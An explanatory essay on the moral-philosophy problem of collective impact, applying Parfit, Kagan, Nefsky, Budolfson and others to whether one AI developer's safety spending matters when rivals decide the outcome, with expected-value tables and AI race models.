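# Whether one developer's safety spending helps avoid a shared catastrophe when rivals decide the outcome

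## Why is it puzzling to pay for safety when rivals decide the outcome?

Companies that build advanced AI systems choose how much to spend on safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and misuse, or researching how to keep it under human control. This work is expensive, and it may slow a company down while its competitors press ahead. If a catastrophe depends on what the whole industry does, one company's spending may also make no difference to whether it happens. Its rivals may do enough to prevent the catastrophe without its help, or so little that the catastrophe happens anyway.

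Moral philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the problem of collective impact, or the inefficacy problem. It arises in collective impact cases, where enough acts of one kind would change an important outcome but no single act seems to make a difference. An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Voting, cutting carbon emissions and giving up meat are standard examples. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) sees a conflict in these cases between two things most people believe: that people should join shared efforts to improve the world, and that the difference an act would make matters a great deal in deciding whether to do it.

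The puzzle is that each company, looking only at its own choice, finds contributing pointless, even though the companies together could clearly bring about the good result by contributing. Powerlessness alone isn't puzzling. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, points out that if a company really can do nothing about an outcome, a moral theory that implies it shouldn't bother is correct.

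### Drops of Water

The standard example of the problem is Drops of Water, from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, suffering from intense thirst, and a thousand altruists nearby each have a pint of water. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart, which will be driven into the desert and the water shared equally among the men. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) raises the number on each side to ten thousand, so that each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about one drop, which is too little for him to feel the difference.

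One of the altruists might reason that the men will feel the same with or without her pint, and that an act that doesn't change their suffering does nothing for them. She would conclude that their suffering gives her no reason to add the pint, and that she may as well drink it. The other 9,999 altruists can reason the same way. If they all do, the cart sets off empty and every man goes on suffering, even though the altruists had a full pint for each of them.

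Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, but people disagree about where the reasoning fails. Parfit denied that a drop makes no difference to the men's suffering. Suppose there are a thousand men and a thousand altruists, and a hundred of the altruists have already poured in their pints, so that each man will get a tenth of a pint. One more pint makes no change that any man can notice. If pain cannot ease without the sufferer noticing, each man's pain is still at least as bad as before. The same goes for every pint up to the thousandth. Then a man who drinks a whole pint would be in at least as much pain as a man who drinks a tenth of one, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that pain can ease by amounts too small to notice.

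Parfit knew that many people would not believe this, and he preferred to base his argument on what the altruists do together. He argued that each ought to pour in a pint if enough pints would relieve the men, if a pint from everyone would relieve them most, and if each altruist knows this and believes that enough of the others will pour. An AI developer that expects too few of its rivals to invest in safety does not meet the last condition, so Parfit's principle does not apply to that developer.

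Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, disputes a different step. She argues that an act can help even if it makes no difference, by making a causal contribution that is not superfluous.

### From Glover to Gothenburg

Parfit adapted Drops of Water from a case by Jonathan Glover, who had opened the discussion nine years earlier. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, began with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover observed that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody is always willing to take that job too. Most people give the excuse little credit in such cases, but Glover thought it very hard to refute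 for anyone who judges decisions mainly by the difference they make.

Kagan (2011) brought the problem back to the centre of debate about consequentialism, the view that the results of acts determine whether they are right or wrong. Nefsky published a reply the same year, and much of the later literature supports one or the other. In June 2025 the University of Gothenburg in Sweden held a three-day conference on the problem, *The Ethics of Inefficacy* (2025), where Nefsky gave the keynote lecture. Another speaker, Zach Barnett, gave a talk called "Is There an Inefficacy Problem?", so even the problem's existence was still in dispute. Routledge scheduled the resulting book, Wieland, van Oeveren and Gunnemyr's *The Ethics of Inefficacy* (2026), for October 2026, as the first edited volume devoted entirely to the problem.

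The conference organisers listed climate change, overfishing, injustice in the clothing industry and divestment from unethical companies as their examples. In most of these, a very large number of people each have a tiny share in the result. Advanced AI has only a few leading developers, some far larger than others, and a safety programme at one of them is not a negligible contribution. If that developer's spending makes no difference, the reason is probably not that its contribution is too small.

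### Four ways of making no difference

The effect of an act may be too small for anyone to notice. Glover gave the example of using an electric heater during a power shortage, which might keep the whole community without electricity for a hundredth of a second longer. That loss is below what he called a discrimination threshold, the smallest change that people can detect. To show why such losses still count, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No bandit noticeably harms any villager this time, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover therefore proposed a principle of divisibility, under which each contributor to a harm that is a matter of degree is responsible for a nonzero fraction of it.

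A contribution can also be large and still change nothing. It tips the outcome only if it takes the total across a threshold, the number or amount of contributions at which the outcome changes, and the total may be far above or below that. Elections are Glover's example. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote far from that point doesn't change the winner. Glover did not extend his principle of divisibility to these absolute thresholds, since a victory can't be divided into fractions. Parfit described a latecomer who reaches the water cart when it is already full. The latecomer knows that another pint would only go down the drain, and so has no reason to pour.

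Another difficulty is pre-emption, in which, if one party holds back, another does the same thing with the same effect. Glover's weapons scientist is an example, as is the philosopher Bernard Williams's better-known case of George the chemist. The act may be large, and may even be the one that crosses the threshold, but somebody else would have crossed it otherwise. Venkatesh finds the same pattern in the clothing trade. A manufacturer that improves conditions for its workers loses business to a rival that treats its workers more harshly, so the harm continues at another firm. An AI company might say the same about delaying a dangerous product if a competitor would release a similar one. Pre-emption can also undercut good acts, since a safety test adds nothing if another laboratory would have run the same test at the same time.

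Pre-emption is easy to claim too quickly, because the replacement has to be both certain and equivalent. Venkatesh thinks that cutting a tonne of one's own carbon emissions probably reduces the world's total, but by less than a tonne, because other people use part of what one leaves unused. Likewise, a competitor might replace only some of the risk that a careful developer avoids.

Lastly, the outcome may already be settled before anyone makes the choice. People often believe this for poor reasons. One common mistake Venkatesh lists is inferring "what I do makes no difference" from "the problem will still exist, whatever I do". Climate change will happen whatever one household does, but the household may still affect how much of it happens. A developer could make the same mistake by concluding that safety work is pointless because some harm from AI seems inevitable.

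These conditions can overlap. For example, a small company may face a total far from the threshold in an industry whose largest member has already fixed its budget. But the conditions call for different replies. Arguing that tiny effects count doesn't help a company whose effect is pre-empted, and arguing from the chance of tipping an election doesn't help a voter who learns that the count finished yesterday.

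### Open and closed cases

Nefsky calls a case open when the outcome still depends on what people will do, and closed when it is already settled. She turns Drops of Water, an open case, into a closed one, Certain Water, by adding a perfectly reliable machine that will top up the cart after the altruists have poured. The men will now drink their fill whether ten thousand people contribute or nobody does. An altruist's pint might still be part of what relieves a man's thirst, but his relief doesn't depend on the altruists.

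Her other pair of examples concerns the climate. In the actual world, some serious harm will come regardless, but a huge amount still depends on future emissions, so the case is open. In an imaginary world past a point of no return, the worst possible damage will follow whatever anyone does, so the case is closed. Nefsky argues that people should have additional or stronger reasons to act in the open cases. If she is right, a theory is incomplete when it implies that people have the same reason to act in both cases because they "take part" or "express concern" equally in both.

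Some people still feel that one should not join in causing a harm that nobody can now prevent. Nefsky accepts that they may be right, and she shares the feeling in certain cases. But she claims that this is a separate problem, for which George the chemist is the standard example, and that confusing the two has misled many writers. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023), one of Nefsky's critics, also excludes inevitable outcomes from the collective impact problem.

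A company rarely knows whether a rival's safety decision is still open or already settled. Its main rival may have made a final decision about its safety budget last month, in private. To everyone outside the rival's boardroom, the decision would still seem open, because they don't know it has been made.

### What the facts favour and what the evidence favours

That gap between fact and knowledge is why we distinguish objective from subjective reasons. Objective reasons depend on what the facts favour doing, and subjective reasons depend on what the agent's evidence favours doing. Suppose a company has good grounds for thinking that its safety research will complete an industry-wide defence. It pays for the research, but it later emerges that two other firms had secretly abandoned their share of the work, so the defence could never have held. The company's evidence favoured paying, but it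 is much harder to say whether the facts did.

Many philosophers would be content with the subjective reason. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, note that consequentialists such as Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan are in principle committed to denying that there is an objective reason to act when the act makes no difference. These consequentialists can soften this by adding that an agent who does not know what others will do may still expect some good from acting. Gunnemyr and Touborg instead defend a reason that holds even given all the relevant information, including the fact that one's own contribution did not change the result.

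Having a reason to act is also much weaker than having an obligation. Gunnemyr and Touborg mean pro tanto reasons, which favour an act but may be outweighed. If donating a pint requires some sacrifice, there is also a reason against donating. Nefsky observes in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that someone who says "it won't make any difference" is questioning whether there is any moral reason to act, and not only whether there is a duty. Showing that there is a reason would therefore answer the remark but leave open whether there is a duty. Nefsky's own view is that duties in these cases are imperfect: a person must refrain from driving or flying enough of the time, but not on every occasion.

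Proof that safety spending has some point would not show that a developer must spend a tenth of its budget on it, or anything at all once other commitments have a claim on the funds. Asker, drawing on Nefsky's own criticisms of rival theories, sets a stricter test, which requires an adequate solution to find a reason weighty enough that a minor gain in pleasure or convenience does not easily outweigh it. The costs of safety work at an AI company are seldom minor, so they could still outweigh a reason that passes Asker's test.

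### Two imaginary industries

In the three-of-five case, five developers of equal size each decide whether to invest in safety or skimp on it. The world avoids catastrophe if at least three of them invest. Each developer decides once, without seeing or influencing the others' decisions, and the catastrophe either happens in full or not at all. Real industries are messier on all these points, but the simple version shows exactly when one company's investment matters.

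Whether any one of the five developers can change the outcome depends on how many of the other four invest. If none or one does, the total cannot reach three, and catastrophe comes whichever way this developer chooses. If three or four do, the world is safe without it. Its choice decides the outcome only when exactly two of the others invest, which is true in six of the sixteen possible patterns of their choices. Some patterns may be much more likely than others, so the chance of deciding the outcome need not be six in sixteen, but it can be greater than zero, which is where the expected-value reply to the problem starts.

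If four developers invest in safety, each can truthfully say that the world would have been safe without its money, even though together they kept it safe. Parfit described a similar case, in which five people stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners and four would have been enough. Given what the others do, none of the five makes a difference, but it would be very strange to conclude that nobody saved the miners.

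The dominant-rival case has two very unequal developers. Avoiding catastrophe takes 90 units of pooled safety effort. The large rival gives either 100 units or none, and the small developer gives either one unit or none, so there are four possible combinations. Again, neither choice influences the other.

| Rival gives | Small developer gives | Total effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | Catastrophe averted |
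| 100 | 0 | 100 | Catastrophe averted |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Catastrophe |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Catastrophe |

When the rival gives 100 units, the small developer's one unit raises the total from 100 to 101, but the world was already safe. When the rival gives nothing, the unit raises the total from zero to one, 89 short of the 90 needed. The unit could change the outcome only if the rival gave at least 89 units but fewer than 90, and the rival can give only 0 or 100. So the small developer's chance of making a difference is exactly zero, however likely the rival is to invest, whereas a voter in a national election has a tiny chance of deciding the result.

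Yet the case is open, in Nefsky's sense, until the rival chooses. The outcome depends entirely on that choice, and the small developer has no influence over it. An outcome can therefore be open even if some of the people involved can't affect it. Drops of Water doesn't show this, because all the altruists in it are in the same position.

The inequality also weakens the best argument that there must be a reason to contribute. The altruists' reasoning looked wrong because it led to disaster when everybody followed it. Gunnemyr and Touborg turn that thought into the principle that if a bad outcome occurs where different behaviour would have produced the best one, at least one of those involved failed to do what they had objective reason to do. Suppose all five developers in the three-of-five case skimp. Given what the others did, none of them would have changed the outcome by investing alone.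 By the principle, at least one of them still had a reason to invest, and since the five are in the same position, they all did.

In the dominant-rival case, the same principle gives only the rival a reason to invest, because its choice alone decides the outcome. Its failure to give its 100 units is enough to explain the catastrophe. If both developers act only where they can make a difference, the rival invests and the world is safe, even though the small developer keeps its unit.

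Parfit's way of identifying the people who together cause a harm supports the same conclusion. He counted only the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without some such limit, he remarked, one could add Fred Astaire to a pair of murderers, since the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently. When catastrophe comes in the dominant-rival case, the smallest group is the rival alone. The small developer, with its single unsent unit, is excluded, as Fred Astaire is in Parfit's example.

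## Is a small chance of tipping the outcome reason enough?

A developer may have good reason to invest in safety even if its investment will probably change nothing, because that investment might be the one that prevents the catastrophe. This expected-value argument is the usual consequentialist reply to the problem of collective impact. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives is worth as much as the certainty of saving one.

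### Buying chickens by the crate

The standard example comes from Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). A shopper is deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken, and Kagan assumes that the chicken suffers more than the shopper would enjoy eating it. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, placing a new order whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases therefore have no effect on the farm, but about one in 25 leads it to raise and kill 25 more chickens. If the shopper doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold, her expected effect is one chicken's worth of suffering, the same as if he ordered a new chicken after every sale.

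If the butcher orders a crate of T chickens after every T sales, the shopper has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens, so she knows her expected effect is one chicken even if she doesn't know T. Kagan calls these triggering cases. In another of his examples, each person in a fishing village can take one extra fish from the lake without harm, until the extra catch reaches some unknown number, too few fish are left to breed, and the stock crashes.

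Kagan then corrects his own first description, which suggests that only the 25th buyer makes a difference. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, all 25 make a difference, because the order would not have gone out if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy, none of them makes a difference, not even the 50th, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. Whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the buyer's place in the queue. The shopper's chance is still 1 in 25, provided she has no evidence about the day's total. Likewise, when exactly three developers invest in the three-of-five case, all three make a difference.

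Kagan rejects a simpler method, which credits each contributor with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. On the equal-share method, each has saved five lives, so the fifth person would be right to join the group instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die, even though joining saves nobody. The expected-value answer avoids this mistake because it counts only the chance that a person's contribution changes the result.

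A party should therefore contribute if its chance of tipping the outcome, multiplied by the loss it would avert, is greater than the cost of contributing.

### The numbers for five developers

In the three-of-five case, a developer tips the outcome if exactly two of its four rivals invest. If each rival invests independently with probability p, the probability that two particular rivals invest and the other two skimp is p²(1−p)². There are six ways to choose the two that invest, so the chance of tipping the outcome is 6p²(1−p)².

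If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 and investing costs 100, in the same units of value, investing is worthwhile when its chance of tipping the outcome is greater than 1 in 100.

| Probability that each rival invests | Chance of tipping the outcome | Expected loss averted | Worth a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 3,750 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.0486 | 486 | Yes |
| 0.01 | about 0.0006 | about 6 | No |

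Investing is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.043 and about 0.957. The range is symmetric because the formula gives the same answer for p and 1−p. The fifth developer can therefore keep its money if every rival is 99% likely to invest, because the world is almost certainly safe, and also if every rival is 99% likely to skimp, because catastrophe is almost certain. Many people will find the second conclusion harder to accept, even though it follows from the same formula.

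The result for careless rivals also depends on the size of the loss. When p is 0.01, investing is worthwhile if the catastrophe is at least 1,700 times as bad as the cost of the investment. A disaster that killed millions of people would easily meet that threshold. But these figures count the loss to everyone. A company that would bear only a hundredth of the loss, and cared only about its own share, would value its investment at 37.5 even when p is 0.5, so it would not pay 100 for it.

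The formula also assumes that the rivals choose independently, which may not be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that market conditions will make every rival 99% likely to invest, and a 50% chance that they will make every rival 99% likely to skimp. Each rival is still 50% likely to invest overall, but the chance that exactly two do so falls from 0.375 to about 0.0006. Developers that respond to the same pressures will tend to make the same choice, so any one of them is less likely to tip the outcome.

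A developer with no idea what its rivals will do might treat every number of investing rivals, from zero to four, as equally likely. It would then have a 1 in 5 chance of tipping the outcome and an expected benefit of 2,000, a fifth of the total loss. This matches the chicken example, where the expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect per purchase.

In the dominant-rival case, the chance of tipping the outcome is zero, so the expected benefit is zero however bad the catastrophe would be. Kagan accepts this kind of conclusion. He imagines a shopper who has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. She knows that a 67th purchase will make no difference, so consequentialists have no objection to it unless it influences other people. The small developer likewise knows that its unit is useless, whatever its rival does. Pre-emption also makes the expected benefit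 zero, since a contribution that somebody else would have replaced averts nothing.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* adds that when everyone else is certain to cause the harm, the blame belongs to them and not to consequentialism. The objection to the theory would be much stronger if people could all follow it successfully and still cause the disaster together.

### Buffers and what people know

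Kagan's calculation relies on the shopper's ignorance. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know enough to put their chance of making a difference far below 1 in T. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour buys the rest to burn in a stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month.

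The threshold is therefore the 18,001st sale, and crossing it would lead to 5,000 extra shirts. One purchase would have an expected effect of one shirt only if the chance of sales coming to exactly 18,001 were about 1 in 5,000. A customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that the chance is much lower, because the buffer of unsold shirts keeps sales well away from the threshold.

Budolfson finds similar buffers in real supply chains. Wholesalers sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers in a bad year may feed their cattle less instead of keeping fewer. These buffers can be small if they are reliable. He compares them to a lead in an election. Once voters know that one candidate is reliably ahead, the chance that one vote will decide the result becomes almost infinitesimal.

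He argues that Kagan and the philosophers Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross make an invalid inference. They infer that if n people acting together would have an effect E, one person's expected effect is E divided by n. This follows only if that person doesn't know how many others will act and also has no evidence about how far the total is likely to be from the threshold.

The three-of-five case supports this. Dividing the loss of 10,000 by five gives an average of 2,000, but the expected benefit is 486 when p is 0.1 and about 6 when p is 0.01. Evidence can also raise the expected benefit above the average, to 3,750 when p is 0.5.

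Small groups are less vulnerable to Budolfson's objection than large ones, because a moderate tendency towards carelessness does less to reduce one developer's chance of tipping the outcome. In an industry of 101 developers where at least 51 must invest, that chance is about 8% when p is 0.5, but only about 1 in 77,000 when p is 0.3. In the three-of-five case, the same change in p reduces it only from 37.5% to about 26%.

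In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion about chickens. He argues that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so an act is less likely to have an effect but will have a larger one if it does. He also thinks Budolfson focuses too much on the short term. Ranchers may keep the same number of cattle this year whatever happens to prices, but lower profits can discourage newcomers and lead others to leave the business.

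Hedden's main reply is that people seldom know where the thresholds lie. Unlike Richard's customer, an ordinary shopper doesn't know the exact threshold or the sales history, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds in the world chicken market. Someone who knows only that buffers exist can't infer much about whether the total is close to a threshold. Hedden concedes that voters are different, since they can learn from polls roughly how close the race is.

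He also notes that Richard may choose his stock to keep demand far from the threshold, and a customer who knew this would expect it to be far away even without seeing any figures. Hedden thinks this unlikely in a market with many independent producers. Past totals can also be a poor guide. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, points out that Budolfson's argument needs fairly predictable behaviour, and that shoppers' habits may become unpredictable when a social movement is urging them to change.

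Like voters, AI developers know something about what others will do. A developer with four rivals can follow their publications, hiring and public commitments, and probably knows more about their plans than a shopper knows about world chicken sales. But developers share some of the shopper's ignorance, because nobody knows how much safety work would be enough. This uncertainty can greatly change a developer's chance of tipping the outcome. Suppose a developer is certain that all four rivals will skimp on safety, but thinks the number of investors needed to prevent catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from one to five. There is a 1 in 5 chance that one investor is enough, so its chance of tipping the outcome is 0.2, whereas it would be zero if the developer knew that more were needed. Its chance would also be 0.2 if it knew that one, two, three or all four rivals were investing.

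The same uncertainty would give the small developer a chance of tipping the outcome in the dominant-rival case. If the total needed were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 101 units, its one unit would have a 1 in 101 chance of being decisive, whichever choice the rival made. This even spread overstates the small developer's chance, because safety might also need no effort at all, or more than the whole industry can supply. The chance is exactly zero in the original example only because the threshold is fixed at 90 units and everyone knows it.

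### Tiny chances and tiny differences

In a survey of the subject, Nefsky objects that the expected-value answer must rely on either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. She cites Budolfson's argument about buffers for the tiny chances and adapts Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers for the tiny differences. In her version, a thousand people each flip a switch that slightly raises the current running through a single victim. Suppose each torturer's expected contribution is a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain, and each gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. The massage may be worth more than the expected harm, in which case the expected-value rule would permit every one of them to flip a switch, although the victim ends up in agony.

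*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* replies that this has little to do with whether individual acts make a difference. If a thousand massages are worth more than the victim's pain, the case raises the old question of whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a great harm to one. If they aren't, at least one of the increases in pain must matter at least as much as a massage, because together the increases make up the pain. This is a convincing defence of the arithmetic, though people who refuse to add up benefits in this way will still dislike the result.

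With a single catastrophe, the problem of tiny differences disappears, because a developer that tips the outcome averts the whole disaster. The problem of tiny chances remains. Parfit (1981) argued in *Correspondence* that a tiny risk of minor harm may be negligible, but a tiny risk of catastrophic harm is not. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), another post on the same blog, calls ignoring very unlikely possibilities the "Rounding to Zero Fallacy".

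Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that when agents ignore every possibility below some probability cut-off, their decisions depend on how they describe the situation. Suppose a developer ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100, and each of its four rivals independently invests with probability 0.1. There are six patterns in which exactly two rivals invest, each with probability 0.0081. If the developer considers these patterns one at a time, it ignores them all and doesn't invest. If it groups them together as "two rivals invest", their combined probability is 0.0486, so it invests.

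Barrington finds two further problems with using a cut-off. Agents who use one don't care how unlikely an ignored possibility is, so a developer that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 would treat a chance of 0.0006 just like a chance of one in a billion. They also don't care how bad an ignored outcome would be, so the developer would act the same way whether the catastrophe killed a thousand people or everyone. These are good reasons against a cut-off, but they don't give the small developer in the dominant-rival case a reason to spend on safety, because its chance of tipping the outcome is zero even without rounding.

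Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* raises a different dilemma, in which the expected-value answer is either too weak or too strong. It may be too weak because the chance that one car trip matters is so small. Budolfson argues that because so many other people are driving, a trip that takes emissions over a threshold only makes the crossing happen an instant sooner. Nefsky replies that every trip would count if emissions happened to peak exactly at a threshold, but she thinks this is very unlikely. The expected harm of a drive might then be too small to outweigh even minor pleasures.

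Nefsky argues that if the expected harm is large enough to count, the answer becomes too strong. Ms Lavish drives her large car along a scenic highway almost every Sunday for fun. She also flies often and heats an indoor pool. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment, usually cycles or takes the bus, and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's. The two drives therefore have the same expected value, and if Lavish's drive is wrong, so is Green's. A defender can say that Lavish does wrong far more often, but Nefsky finds it implausible that Green does anything wrong at all.

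Green accepts that this won't persuade anyone who already believes people should always maximise expected value. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) hold that reasons to contribute should be proportional to expected benefits, and they think other writers have answered both the "too weak" and the "too strong" objections. Green's example is about small acts that people repeat throughout their lives, so it has less force against a company that decides once whether to run a safety programme, with a large share of the result at stake. It would matter more if a developer that already spent heavily on safety had to approve each further project on the same terms as one that had never spent anything.

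### Does every case contain a threshold?

The expected-value answer assumes that at least one contribution could make a difference. If many acts together did great harm but no single act could ever make things worse, every contributor's expected effect would be zero. Kagan admits that such a case would be a serious problem for consequentialism, but argues that none is possible.

Kagan uses a version of the torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. The victim says he is not in pain with no switches on, and says he is with all thousand on. If no switch changed how he felt, then by the step-by-step reasoning Parfit applied to the pints, he would still deny being in pain with all thousand on. So at least one switch must change how he feels. Kagan expects no sudden jump from comfort to agony, and the change might be only a slight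 hesitation, or reports of mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. The victim might miss it when comparing two neighbouring settings directly, and notice it only when comparing each with no current.

This reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, although taking enough grains clearly doesn't. Nefsky answered Kagan in 2011 by distinguishing two versions of his argument. The first leaves out the victim's answers and is simply that pain could never build up if no step increased it. In her view, that treats a sorites argument as a simple proof that there are no vague boundaries, which is a very controversial response to the paradox. The second relies on the victim's answers, and so assumes that they perfectly indicate what he feels. Hedden also questions that assumption, because bodily damage might affect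 what the victim says without affecting his pain.

In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett tries to reach Kagan's conclusion without either assumption. He returns to the thirsty travellers and attacks a principle he calls No Small Improvement, which says that adding or removing one drop of water can't make a person's suffering better or worse. Suppose 10,000 travellers have shared 5,000 pints, each containing 10,000 drops, in the way that relieves the most suffering. Since nobody can hold more than a pint, at least 5,000 travellers have some water. If the principle is true, taking one drop from each of them harms nobody, and the collected water, at least half a pint, can relieve another traveller's suffering. This contradicts the assumption that the original distribution relieved the most suffering.

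A defender of the principle could reply that suffering is too imprecise for there to be a best distribution. Barnett's other argument avoids this reply. The travellers stand on a staircase of 10,000 steps, with one drop in the canteen on the bottom step, two on the next, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom proposes that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step. She would gain a great deal, and by No Small Improvement nobody else would lose anything, so there should be less suffering overall. But there would still be one traveller on each step, and if they all feel thirst in the same way, rearranging them can't reduce the total.

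In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021) strengthen the argument using just three travellers. Suppose one drop makes no difference to a person's suffering but two drops do, and that Alice has three drops, Bob two and Carla one. Carla gains two drops and the others lose one each, which supposedly reduces the total suffering. Bob, who now has one drop, then gains two while the others lose one each, and finally Alice does the same. The total suffering has supposedly fallen three times, but each traveller has as many drops as at the start.

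One possible answer is that a group can suffer more even if none of its members does. Carlson and colleagues take this seriously because some mental states do seem to work that way. If Alice and Bob understand the same three facts about universities, and Alice forgets one but learns a new one, neither understands more than before, but together they do. If suffering were similar, a pint poured into the cart could relieve the travellers as a group without relieving any one of them, which would be a reason to pour it.

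They then argue that this way of avoiding the conclusion fails. Suppose 100 drops is the smallest amount that affects anyone's suffering, and Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. If Dee gets 100 more and Ed loses 99, Dee suffers less and Ed suffers the same, so the pair suffers less. If Dee then loses 99 and Ed gets 100, the pair suffers less again, and each has 501 drops. One extra drop each has therefore reduced the suffering of two people, although it takes 100 drops to affect either of them. They think accepting this would border on the absurd.

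Hedden offers a more direct argument. If one thing is exactly as tall as a second, and the second is exactly as tall as a third, the first is exactly as tall as the third. He thinks the same is true of "exactly as painful as". A series of exactly equal pains therefore can't lead from comfort to agony, so some neighbouring pains must differ, even if the victim can't tell which. This means a single drop may seem to do nothing even if it does something. But the argument depends on a claim about comparisons that Hedden admits is difficult to prove to anyone who doubts it.

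Hedden allows one kind of exception. Two outcomes may be on a par, so that neither is better but they aren't equal either, as when someone compares two very different careers. If each switch on the torture machine increased the pain but also changed it from burning to throbbing or back again, each outcome might be on a par with the one before, even though the last was far worse than the first. A person with no idea how many others will flip their switches may still have reason to refrain. Flipping and refraining are equally likely to lead to each of the outcomes in between, but only flipping can lead to the worst outcome and only refraining can lead to the best. Hedden points out that at least one theory of decisions under uncertainty forbids flipping for this reason.

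These arguments make a strong case that tiny contributions can matter, but not that each of them does. Barnett concludes that the travellers will suffer more if one altruist keeps her pint. As Carlson and colleagues point out, he has shown only that there is a threshold somewhere between no water and a full pint. Unless her pint takes a traveller across a threshold, that traveller will suffer just as much without it. So the altruist, like Kagan's shopper, has only a chance of making a difference.

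### Thresholds when the harm is one catastrophe

The three-of-five case has a built-in threshold, so a developer could accept No Small Improvement, reject everything Kagan says about pain, and still have a 0.375 chance of tipping the outcome when p is 0.5. The disagreement between Budolfson and Hedden matters much more to that developer, because its decision depends on how close it expects the total to be to the threshold.

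A real catastrophe might not have a definite threshold, because whether a given amount of safety work is enough could depend on luck, such as which flaw an attacker happens to find. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* considers a similar objection about overfishing, that if a stock's collapse also depends on chance events, there is no definite number of fish at which it collapses. The post answers that this confuses contingency with indeterminacy. In the circumstances that actually arise, some number of fish is one too many, even if nobody could have known which. Likewise, if circumstances fix whether a given amount of safety work succeeds, there is a threshold, and uncertainty about those circumstances only makes a developer less sure where it is.

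Kagan mentions cases in which each act has its own chance of triggering the harm, regardless of what others do. If every careless developer had some independent chance of causing a catastrophe, one company's safety spending would lower the overall risk even if all its rivals skimped.

The debate about drops of water would matter again if the harm came by degrees, for example if AI-written falsehoods slowly wore down people's trust in what they read. One company's share of the harm might then be too small for anyone to notice. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that in every such case either many contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones, and that the expected value is much the same either way. The word "catastrophe" is also vague, since there may be no exact number of deaths at which a disaster becomes one. But a company that prevents one death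 has made a difference, whatever people call the event.

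## Does one developer's safety spending really leave the outcome unchanged?

In both imaginary industries, developers cannot influence one another. Real companies watch their competitors, so a company's safety spending might affect what its rivals do, even if it could never change the outcome by itself. Economists study these reactions with models of AI races, in which developers compete to be first but share the danger of a catastrophe.

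*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first successful AI, and a team that takes more precautions is less likely to win. The others stop work once one team succeeds, so only the winner's precautions affect whether a catastrophe happens.

Under that assumption, a team's precautions can help only if the team might win, and they also make winning less likely. Suppose two evenly matched teams would each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if they won. If one team cut its risk to 10% without slowing down, the overall risk would fall from 30% to 20%. If the precautions also cut its chance of winning from 50% to 30%, the overall risk would be 24%, and if they cut that chance to zero, the overall risk would stay at 30%.

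### When the catastrophe cancels out

A more recent model seems to show that even an enormous catastrophe gives racing developers no reason to hold back. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first appeared December 2025) describes two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D, whoever deployed it.

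The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

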